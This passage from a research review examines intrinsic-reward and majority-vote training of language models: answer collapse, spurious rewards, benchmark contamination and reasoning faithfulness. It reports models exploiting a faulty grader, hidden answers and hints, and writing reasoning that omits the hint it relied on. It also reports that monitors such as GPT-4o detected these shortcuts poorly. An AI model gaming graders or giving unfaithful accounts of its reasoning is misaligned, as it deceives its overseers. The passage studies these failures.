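Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. The network first learned from labelled examples until it was right 82% to 92% of the time, then went through majority-vote training without labels.

The experiments compared a plain version of the network with an antisymmetric one. The antisymmetric version processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and used the difference between the results, which cancelled any bias that was the same for every input.

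| Network | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| Antisymmetric, no shared bias | 0 of 168 |
| Antisymmetric, strong shared bias added back | 335 of 336 |
| Plain, less accurate start, lowest temperature | 29 of 42 |
| Plain, less accurate start, highest temperature | 37 of 42 |

The first result is partly true by construction, since a network that must give opposite answers to swapped inputs can't give the same answer to every input. The second is better evidence about the cause, because adding back one shared parameter made almost every run collapse. In the plain network, collapse also became more likely as the dataset grew. At the lowest temperature, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

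The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured how strongly problems influenced one another in each network before training, and used these measurements to simulate the outcome. The simulations predicted an average collapse rate of 46%, but 71% of the runs collapsed. They correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71% of the combinations of network, settings and dataset size, while predicting collapse every time would have been correct for 73%.

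The predictions were better at ranking runs by risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that didn't, the method assigned the higher risk to the run that collapsed about 87% of the time. Much of this success came from correctly rating the antisymmetric network without a shared bias as safe.

When the theory was wrong, it almost always underestimated the danger. One plain network started with so few uncertain answers that the theory predicted almost no growth of a shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The errors are partly due to the theory's assumption that the connections between problems stay fixed, when training changed them considerably in some networks. The connections changed little in the plain networks, so the failures there need another explanation. A developer could use such measurements to identify risky models, but not to choose a safe number of training problems.

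### From one answer to a misleading cue

Ding's experiments show that majority-vote training can spread a shared answer bias through a small network. There is good evidence that the same thing can happen in language models, since a model that Shafayat and colleagues trained ended up answering 1 to every problem. But Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model, and nobody has traced that collapse to one shared direction.

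*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives indirect support for such a direction. Before choosing a token, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Tomihari measured how similar these vectors were across different samples, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B.

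One part of each update depends directly on how similar the contexts' vectors are. When a token earns a positive reward in one context, this part also favours the same token in every context with a similar vector. Rewarding the answer 1 on one problem could therefore make it more likely on others. The other part of the update can distinguish between contexts better, and Tomihari's analysis doesn't show which part has the larger effect in majority-vote training.

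Unlike a constant answer, a semantic cue such as a patient's age group or sex can suggest different diagnoses for different patients. For this kind of shortcut to spread, the model would need a tendency to follow the cue that is shared across problems. We can adapt Ding's equations by letting + mean "the diagnosis the cue suggests" and − mean "the other diagnosis", so that v represents this tendency.

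Suppose the model follows the cue in 70% of attempts for 95% of patients. For the other 5%, who are atypical, it follows the cue in only 40%, so the right diagnosis is its most common answer. Separate sharpening would make that answer even more common. With λ = 0.1, however, the shared push towards the cue is initially stronger if the training set has more than about 62 patients. The model would then start to lose its correct answers for the atypical patients.

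This calculation shows what the theory would imply if following a cue behaved like a shared answer bias, but it isn't evidence that cues behave this way. A language model might use many separate features to interpret a patient's age, and training might change them independently. None of the experiments by Ding, He and colleagues or Shafayat and colleagues planted a semantic cue and checked whether intrinsic training strengthened it.

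Training a model on its own labels can also weaken a spurious correlation, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) showed in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. They studied simple classifiers that had learned a misleading feature from labelled data, then trained them on their own labels for new data in which that feature was unrelated to the right answer. In the new data, the feature acts as random noise that makes some correct predictions less confident, so a classifier can often increase its average confidence by ignoring it.

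The proof requires a classifier that starts out reasonably accurate and doesn't rely too much on the misleading feature. The useful features must also separate the data into clear groups. If the classifier ignores the useful features at the start, giving more weight to the misleading one makes all its predictions more confident, so self-training strengthens the shortcut.

The diagnostic example fails a more basic condition because the cue is still right for 90% of the patients in the unlabelled data. Rewarding confidence and agreement therefore does little to discourage the model from following it. A more varied set of patients might help, but only if the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis in that set.

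### Answer keys can teach false cues too

External rewards don't prevent shortcuts either. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. The reward came from an answer key.

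In some runs, the researchers added an irrelevant tag to every factual question, such as a made-up web index number. They then put the same tag on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the model's search rate was 0.9% without the tag and 40.1% with it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. After training without tags, the difference was 1.4 points.

The tag barely changed the model's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 84.4% without it and 83.0% with it. The model could make a pointless search, ignore the results and still solve the problem, so a reward based on the final answer did nothing to discourage such searches. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. When the researchers added a penalty for searches that another model judged unnecessary, the effect of the cues almost disappeared.

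The shortcut formed only under certain conditions. The researchers varied how often the formatting cue appeared with questions that called for a search. At 80%, the cue increased searches on a harder mathematics set by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. Adding programming-related cues to the mathematics problems also had little effect on the model's use of Python. During training, the model's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had hardly improved in mathematics. The researchers conclude that a model can associate a cue with a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well.

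The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers put programming cues on factual questions, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. These results come from one model, with one 30-step run per condition, so the 80% threshold may not apply elsewhere.

A cue can also replace reasoning. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems in which the question number was secretly the correct answer. When rewards came from an answer key, the model learned to use the number. Its reward rose quickly, but the model failed when the researchers removed the number or made it misleading.

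Even a general bias towards one answer can come from external rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues that tried to make a model less inclined to agree with users by rewarding it for correctly judging whether statements were true. After training, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

Intrinsic rewards differ from an answer key when a cue fails. In the diagnostic example, an answer key rewards the model for following the cue with 90 out of 100 patients and for ignoring it with the other 10, whereas a majority vote over many samples rewards it for following the cue with all 100. If the model followed the cue out of a single habit shared across patients, the answer key would at first strengthen that habit too, at about 80% of the majority vote's rate. But the answer key would also reward any reasoning that led to the right diagnosis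 for the 10 atypical patients, which gives the model a chance to learn how they differ from the rest.

That chance can disappear during training. Once the model follows the cue in 95% of its attempts, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts at an atypical case contain no right answer, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from those groups, even with an answer key. An answer key also can't correct the shortcut if the cue is right for every patient in the training data, as the question number was in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

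## Do higher benchmark scores show better reasoning?

A benchmark score can rise because a model reasons better, but also because it formats its answers more reliably, relies more on methods it already had, or recalls questions from its pretraining data. The gain may also look larger than it is if researchers measured the starting score too low. To separate these causes, researchers can train a model on a reward with no useful information and see how much of the gain remains.

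### Random rewards and wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems and changed only the reward. The first run rewarded answers that matched an answer key. The second rewarded answers that matched a majority vote, fixed before training, from 64 attempts per problem by the untrained model. The third rewarded any response that put something in the answer box, and the fourth gave each response a reward of 1 with a probability of one half. The fifth used only problems on which the majority vote was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating the wrong answer.

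The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH500. After 300 steps, every reward had produced a large gain.

| Reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answer format only | 13.8 |

The majority vote looks almost as good as the answer key here, but a coin toss achieved most of the same gain.

Other model families gained much less. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with the answer key, and wrong or random rewards left the Llama models' scores flat or lowered them. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL, the majority-vote method, on ten models. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others.

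The results also depended on the age of the questions. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with the answer key and 10.2 with either random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the answer key had a clear advantage. The other rewards, including the majority vote, changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one question on this 30-question test.

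### A method the model already had

Part of the gain came from the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH500, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on the random or wrong rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Averaged over the rewards, questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain.

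The researchers produced a similar effect without any training by making the model begin every response with a sentence saying that it would use Python, which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a reward that encourages this behavior would help one model and harm the other.

Code use can't explain all of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from responses containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward raised the MATH500 score as much as before. Rewarding answers that matched the answer key also still produced gains. The researchers suggest that training also reduced pointless repetition.

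### How can a random reward change anything?

Under GRPO, a random reward is as likely to give a response a positive advantage as a negative one, so its effects should cancel out. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability.

Suppose clipping takes effect once a token's probability has changed by 20%. After a 20% rise, it cancels further rewards but not penalties, so random rewards push the probability back down on average. After a 20% fall, it cancels penalties but not rewards, so the probability tends to recover. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that a token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to be 1.02. It can only reach the lower limit, so random rewards tend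 to make likely tokens more likely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO favoured whichever action was more likely at the start.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the gains. In their runs with random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had reported roughly the opposite, though they also saw accuracy rise or fall by chance in runs without clipping. Results vary too much between runs for either study to settle whether clipping causes the gains.

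Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, its MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect is not specific to Qwen and that memorised benchmark questions don't explain it. The first conclusion follows from the result, but the second is doubtful because they also describe the model's base version and its teacher as contaminated on MATH500.

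Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. When rewards come from an answer key, correct responses score above the group's mean reward. The "damage" is how much of their combined surplus these responses lose when rewards are random instead. If n of G responses are correct, the average damage is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16 responses, the average damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 3 if 12 are.

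However, n(G − n)/G is also the whole surplus that correct responses would have received from the answer key, so a random reward leaves them with an average surplus of zero, however strong the model is. The variance of the damage also shrinks as models get stronger, which may explain why stronger models fluctuate less during training, but the calculation doesn't explain why they improve.

### Questions from the pretraining data

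If a model saw a benchmark's questions and answers in pretraining, training that reinforces its likely answers could raise its score by helping it recall them. Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorized questions by giving them only the first part of each one. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, saw only the opening words of a question about how many integers n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. It completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7.

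The table shows how often two models exactly reproduced the rest of a question from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions. Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in the newer Qwen3 models.

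To test rewards on questions that no model could have memorised, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of each length and tested it on 300 others. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on 5-step expressions, and these gains mostly disappeared at 10 steps. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined performance.

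Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH500. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it used long arithmetic with decimals, which is a different task from competition mathematics and gives a model less choice of method. A random reward might still bring out a useful method on new competition problems. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions. Recalling the old answers would have failed, so the model must have learned something about how to solve such questions. But it stopped using code when they retold the questions as different stories.

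Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs that it was recalling answers. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens of a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. They also traced the correct answers to particular middle layers of the Qwen model, and could raise or lower its score on contaminated benchmarks by adjusting neurons there.

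The tests on individual layers have a weakness because they count every question that went from wrong to right as memorised, even if the model got it right by switching to code. The comparison between benchmarks is more convincing. On LiveMathBench, the gains were small, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think the model had learned to format and organise its solutions better.

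### Baselines that start too low

The size of a reported gain also depends on the score given for the untrained model. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developers' official figures or with standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores than these. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the official or standardised results.

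*Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training, but it scored about 64% in standardised evaluations. The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%, so using the higher baseline would shrink the gain from about 21 points to about 7.

The prompt probably explains much of this difference. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the scores of the base models, which had not learned to use it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it back to its score without the template. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Training with the random reward raised it only slightly more.

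Better formatting fits this pattern. In the *No Free Lunch* runs, a model gained properly formatted answers but no additional correct ones. More reliable formatting helps anyone who processes the answers automatically, but if a few worked examples in the prompt can produce the same improvement, the training hasn't added any reasoning ability.

The comparison by Chandak and colleagues can't show how much each method adds. It compares trained models' scores from one evaluation with untrained models' scores from another, and the second, better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. To measure the gain, researchers would need to test each model before and after training, using the prompt and settings that suit each version best.

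### One attempt or many

Even with a fair baseline, a higher score may only mean that the model finds the same solutions more reliably. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over all questions. If p is the chance of a right answer on one attempt at a question, then for that question:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k with a large k indicates how many questions the model can solve at all.

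Sharpening can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@8. In the earlier example with ten questions, full sharpening raised pass@1 from 44% to 60%. Pass@8 fell from 98% to the same 60%, because a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from further attempts.

Pass@k can also exaggerate what a model can do. He et al. note that on multiple-choice tests, guessing alone brings it close to 100% as k grows. With four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. Numerical answers are harder to guess, but faulty reasoning can still reach the correct one by luck.

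He et al. present evidence that majority-vote training does more than sharpen. They trained two models on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, without giving them the answers, and compared their accuracy with a vote among 1,024 attempts by the untrained model. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, accuracy could not exceed that vote's score.

| Model | Vote of 1,024 before training | Accuracy of one attempt after training |
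|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Both models beat the limit, the larger one by about five questions. Training on some questions must therefore have changed the answers to others, or the majority answers must have changed during training. He and colleagues conclude that the trained models can solve a broader range of problems, but their comparison doesn't test this. A correct answer that a model gives 10% of the time may lose every vote and still appear in most sets of 30 attempts. Comparing pass@k before and after training would be a better test. Memorisation may have contributed too, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of these questions when given the first 60% of their text.

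### Gains from wrong pseudo-labels

Two of He and colleagues' experiments from the previous section show why a gain is poor evidence that the reward was right. In one, they trained a model on six problems, one at a time. The attempts with the highest rewards were mostly wrong, but the training still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. In the other, they trained on 32 problems chosen because the most common answer among 64 attempts was wrong and made up more than 40% of them. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose, although the most common answer was never correct for more than one or two of the 32 problems, even early in training.

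The model's benchmark scores rose even though it was being rewarded for wrong answers almost every time. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the votes were mostly right. The gain must have come from something that doesn't depend on correct labels, such as better formatting or a general tendency for the model to follow its most confident line of reasoning. Training on correct labels would produce these effects too, so they may also account for part of the gain in runs where the votes were right.

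Wrong labels may still be harmful, since the same reward caused collapse on larger datasets. The second experiment also lacks a run with random rewards on the same 32 problems, which would have shown whether the votes contributed anything.

### From mathematics to code

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training set gave nearly the same score as training directly on its test set. They take this as a sign that such benchmarks no longer distinguish well between methods. Transfer to a different subject is stronger evidence of a general improvement than a higher score on one of these benchmarks.

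The best-known transfer result comes from Intuitor, the self-certainty method of Zhao and colleagues. Training only on mathematics with this method raised Qwen2.5-3B's LiveCodeBench score to 15.3%, while training with an answer key didn't raise it. Neither memorised answers to mathematics questions nor learning to put a number in a box can explain this gain. The code score also kept rising after the MATH500 score had levelled off, which suggests more than a quick fix to the format.

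Higher scores may come from learning to follow instructions rather than from better reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K and zero on both code tests because it responded to the chat template with repetitive nonsense. Intuitor, which uses the model's own confidence as the reward, raised these scores to 71.1% on GSM8K, 9.9% on LiveCodeBench and 29.6% on CRUXEval-O. A model can't learn arithmetic and programming from its own confidence alone, so it must already have had most of these abilities.

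MMLU-Pro was the only benchmark in that comparison run without the chat template. Intuitor raised the 1.5B model's score on it from 29.7% to 31.0% and barely changed the 3B model's. But MMLU-Pro also depends heavily on knowledge, which this training doesn't supply, and even training with the answer key added only two or three points. The small gains are therefore consistent with the instruction-following explanation but don't prove it.

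Two other results support this interpretation. Qwen2.5-7B started at only 2.6% on LiveCodeBench, well below the 3B model, which suggests that its starting score reflected trouble with the prompt rather than an inability to program. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model on programming problems instead of mathematics, it reached the same 15.3%. That run used different settings, but it gives no sign that the gain from mathematics training came from anything specific to mathematics.

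Training the 3B model with the answer key improved its instruction-following almost as much as Intuitor did but didn't help it with code, so instruction-following can't easily explain the difference in code. But Intuitor's advantage in code is weak evidence for a general improvement in reasoning, because it nearly disappears in larger models and depends on the KL penalty.

### Re-testing the failures

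In *IREASONER*, Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha (2026) tried to check directly whether training had corrected mistakes. Their method trains a model on unlabeled images. One copy of the model writes a question about an image, and another attempts it five times. The reward combines agreement among the five answers with agreement among the reasoning steps of the attempts that reached the majority answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on all eight benchmarks, by up to 2.1 points.

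The researchers recorded every question the model failed during training and gave them to the final model, which answered 87% correctly. This is good evidence that training didn't make most of the early mistakes permanent. The improvement also can't be due to the model writing easier questions over time, since the questions were the same.

But some of the failures were probably bad luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If it retries only the questions it failed, it will get about 80% of them right without having learned anything. To find out how much of the 87% came from training, the researchers would need to give the starting model the same second chance, and they don't report doing so. Since the model wrote the questions itself, the figure also depends on how the researchers determined the right answers, which they don't explain in their account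 of the check.

Sunil and colleagues also found that the majority answer was right about 76% of the time in the first 1,000 steps and 93% of the time in the last 500. The majority was therefore fairly reliable in this run, unlike in the 32-problem experiment. Even so, about a quarter of the early votes favoured a wrong answer, and the researchers acknowledge that their reward may reinforce consistent but incorrect reasoning.

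In a final check, the researchers made the trained model answer without writing out its reasoning. It averaged 65.8% over the eight benchmarks, compared with 66.8% with reasoning and 65.3% for the untrained model. About a third of the gain therefore remained without written reasoning, so the training had changed more than the written steps. The researchers interpret the loss of the other two thirds as evidence that the steps contribute to the answer. That may be true, but the untrained model might also do worse without its reasoning, and the paper gives only one set of scores for it.

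## Does the rewarded reasoning meet human standards?

Benchmarks check final answers, but people judging an argument also expect each step to support the next. They expect the writer to consider alternatives, weigh contrary evidence, express confidence in proportion to the evidence, and give the reasons that actually produced the answer. None of the main intrinsic rewards measures whether reasoning meets these standards, and each works against at least one of them.

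| Reasoning norm | Certainty rewards | Majority vote | CoVo's trajectory reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step supports the next | Ignore it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Considering alternatives | Work against it | Ignores it within a response, but penalises less common answers | Works against it, although the curiosity bonus encourages variety |
| Weighing contrary evidence | Work against it | Ignores it | Works against it if the evidence changes the answer |
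| Doubt in proportion to the evidence | Work against it | Ignores the wording, but makes the answers overconfident | Ignores the wording, but favours an early preference |
| The stated reasons produced the answer | Ignore it | Ignores it | Can work against it |

The majority vote will also strengthen careful reasoning indirectly if that reasoning usually leads the model to its most common answer.

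### Coherent, valid and faithful reasoning

Suppose a cyclist rides to a village at 10 km/h and returns along the same road at 15 km/h. A model asked for the average speed adds the two speeds to get 25, halves that, and answers 12.5 km/h. This reasoning is coherent, in that the steps fit together and the arithmetic is right, but the answer is wrong because the cyclist spends more time at the lower speed. If the road is 30 km long, the ride out takes three hours and the ride back two, so the cyclist covers 60 km in five hours, which is 12 km/h. This second argument is valid because its conclusion follows from the facts in the question.

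Reasoning is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. If a model averaged the two speeds and wrote that it had done so, its reasoning was faithful even though the method was bad. The valid argument about the 30 km road would be unfaithful if the prompt had leaked the answer and the model had copied it.

All three kinds of reward can favour the wrong answer here. The mistake is common, so the wrong answer may win the vote. The reasoning is short and predictable, so it tends to score well on a certainty reward. A model that already gives 12.5 a high probability before it writes any reasoning will also score well on consistency.

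Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, tried to measure coherence separately from validity. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with an answer key on GSM8K's grade-school problems, then asked GPT-4o to check the model's reasoning for false premises, false rules, arithmetic mistakes and formatting errors. On problems the model could solve both before and after training, its reasoning became more coherent, with up to 96% free of errors. They conclude that training can improve coherence without producing valid or correct solutions.

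The coherence measure can't establish whether the rewarded reasoning meets human standards, because it counted reasoning as coherent only if the final answer was correct. GPT-4o was also an unreliable judge. Its labels agreed with human labels 57.8% of the time, and a judge that found no errors in any response would have agreed about 50% of the time. The measure is also closer to validity than to coherence, since it counts a wrong formula as an error and a perfect judge would have rejected the answer of 12.5.

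*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B across 13 checkpoints of training with an answer key. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 3.3 points, but the model's internal representation of an arithmetic error inserted into a reasoning step did not change. The same method did detect the effects of training at the output token. In this small model, better answers did not require a better internal representation of mistakes.

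### Alternatives, contrary evidence and doubt

Certainty rewards can make a model reconsider less, as the loss of words such as "but" and "wait" suggested. The majority vote doesn't directly affect reconsideration, but it makes less common answers rarer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* measured the loss of variety by comparing Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's repeated attempts at MATH problems. Lower similarity, higher entropy and less word overlap indicate more variety.

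| Training | Similarity in meaning | Entropy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.150 | 0.688 |
| Answer key (GRPO) | 0.938 | 0.033 | 0.920 |
| Majority vote | 0.914 | 0.065 | 0.927 |
| CoVo | 0.911 | 0.082 | 0.789 |

All three kinds of training made the attempts more alike, and CoVo preserved the most variety. Training with an answer key reduced variety the most on two of the three measures, so intrinsic rewards are not the only cause. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) also found that training with an answer key narrowed the range of solutions. The share of MATH500 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 95.2% to 92.2%.

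A model could solve a problem in 64 different ways without questioning any of them, so variety between attempts doesn't show that the model considers alternatives within an attempt.

An example from the CoVo paper illustrates weighing contrary evidence. Three corners of a parallelogram are (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), and the task is to find x + y at the fourth corner, where x is greater than 7. The model first gets (6, −1), which would make the sum 5. It rejects this point because 6 is not greater than 7, then pairs the corners differently and gets (8, 9), for a correct answer of 17.

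CoVo could penalise this change of course. If other attempts stopped at 5, the middle of the response may be closer to 5 than to 17, which lowers the response's consistency and raises its volatility. CoVo averages over all responses with the same answer, so even those that went straight to 17 would earn less. A response that settled on 5 and never checked the condition would not have this drop in consistency.

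Changing course while reasoning can be a good sign. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Landscape of Thoughts* that correct responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B tended to contain more self-evaluation and self-correction than incorrect ones.

The effect of a certainty reward on stated doubt is harder to predict, because a model can assign high probability to the words "I am not certain". The reward may therefore make a model more certain of its answers without removing its hedges. If the model hedges just as often when it is nearly certain as when it is guessing, readers can't use its hedges to judge how certain it is.

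### Is settling early a good sign?

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* found that correct responses usually moved close to their final answers in the early or middle steps, while incorrect ones wavered for longer. It interprets high consistency as a sign of "a more deliberative reasoning process". In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang and colleagues argue that early confidence can instead mean that the model took a shortcut to an answer and then wrote reasoning to justify it.

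They gave models three possible shortcuts. In one, the prompt presented the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In another, described earlier, the question numbers in the training problems were secretly the answers. In the third, the grader also accepted any number divisible by five. The coding experiments used similar hints and a similarly faulty grader. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed with this help but failed without it, and as faithful if it passed without relying on the help.

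The researchers interrupted each response after every step and made the model answer immediately. They measured its confidence by how concentrated its probabilities were at the start of the answer, plotted this over the course of the response, and took the area under the curve. A large area means the model was confident early.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen shortcut response from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a larger area than a randomly chosen faithful one. Chance would give 0.5.

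| Shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.784 | 0.637 |
| Hidden answer | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Faulty grader | 0.928 | 0.773 |

The paper also gives a slightly lower figure, 0.904, for the faulty grader in mathematics. Early confidence was therefore a good warning sign in mathematics but a weaker one in code.

Both papers can be right because they compare different groups. CoVo compared correct answers with incorrect ones. In the experiments with hints, Zhang and colleagues compared correct answers that depended on a shortcut with correct answers that didn't. A correct answer reached through a shortcut counts as a success in CoVo's comparison.

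The two findings do conflict if early settling becomes a reward. One confidence measure that Zhang and colleagues tested is the average probability per token of the correct answer, which equals e^(−d), where d is CoVo's distance. When there was a hint, the shortcut and faithful responses both ended in the correct answer, so this probability measures how close each response was to its own final answer. With hidden answers in mathematics, the area under the curve of this probability was larger for the shortcut response in 94.7% of pairs. CoVo only considers which candidate answer is closest, but an answer that is very probable from the start will usually be the closest, so CoVo would tend to reward these shortcuts.

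The difficulty of the problem may matter too. Someone who answers 7 × 8 immediately probably knows the answer, but an immediate answer to a hard problem is more likely to be a guess. Settling on an answer early could therefore look like a good sign overall and still be a bad sign on hard problems.

| Problems | Settled early | Settled late |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 380 of 400 right (95%) | 90 of 100 right (90%) |
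| Hard | 20 of 100 right (20%) | 160 of 400 right (40%) |
| All | 400 of 500 right (80%) | 250 of 500 right (50%) |

CoVo's measurements give this explanation only limited support. The average volatility of correct responses was 0.227 on CommonsenseQA and 0.386 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, so the model settled later on the harder test. But incorrect responses settled much later on both, with averages of 0.761 and 0.867. The paper's curves also compare responses with the same number of steps, which roughly controls for difficulty.

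Zhou and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with CoVo's, because they also compared correct responses with incorrect ones and found that the incorrect ones settled sooner. With one prompting method, incorrect responses approached their answers 20% to 40% of the way through, and correct ones only in the last fifth. CoVo's notion of distance comes from this work. Zhou and colleagues use e^d, which always ranks the candidate answers in the same order as d.

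The choice of candidate answers may explain the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues used the options of multiple-choice questions, whereas CoVo uses the answers from the model's other attempts. If most attempts reach the correct answer, the reasoning in an incorrect response may stay closer to that answer than to its own final answer until the last few steps. Late settling would then partly show that an answer is unpopular, and CoVo's reward would partly be a form of majority voting.

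The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is also limited because it comes from two-dimensional plots of responses to 50 mathematics problems. On another dataset, StrategyQA, correct responses became more consistent than incorrect ones from about 60% of the way through, which is closer to CoVo's finding.

### Do the stated reasons produce the answer?

In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, the written reasoning does not support the answer. In one, a model calculated that x was about 6.61, rounded it down to 6 and wrote that 17/6 was approximately 3/7. It then gave the hinted answer, 60, without mentioning the hint. In the other, a model trained with the faulty grader correctly found that two terms contributed 1 and 15 to a sum. It answered 15 instead of 16, and the grader accepted this because 15 is divisible by five.

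GPT-4o was poor at detecting shortcuts by reading the responses. The researchers measured its performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most shortcuts and raises few false alarms. On mathematics responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GPT-4o scored 0.60 to 0.64, while the early-confidence method scored 0.73 to 0.91. If half the responses were shortcuts, labelling every response a shortcut would score 0.67. However, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the response and not the question, so it could not see the hint.

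Asking the model how confident it was didn't reliably detect shortcuts either. It worked fairly well when the prompt mentioned a professor, scoring 0.763 on the detection table's 0-to-1 scale. But it scored 0.406 with the hidden answer and 0.475 with the faulty grader, both slightly worse than chance. A model's stated confidence may therefore not reflect how early it committed to an answer.

None of these experiments used an intrinsic reward. The closest evidence comes from Sunil and colleagues. Their agreement-trained model lost only one point on average when it had to answer without written reasoning, so most of its correct answers probably didn't depend on the written steps.

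Intrinsic training seems unlikely to make reasoning much more faithful. GRPO reinforces every written step of a rewarded response, whether or not it influenced the answer, and CoVo favours answers that the model preferred from the start. By contrast, in *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen and colleagues propose a reward with a term that measures how much the reasoning shapes the answer.

### Training models to explain themselves

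One hope was that models would rely on better reasons if they learned to explain their answers. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using six models with 140 to 774 million parameters. The models either answered commonsense questions or decided how two sentences were logically related. Some learned only the answers, while others also learned to write explanations from human-written examples.

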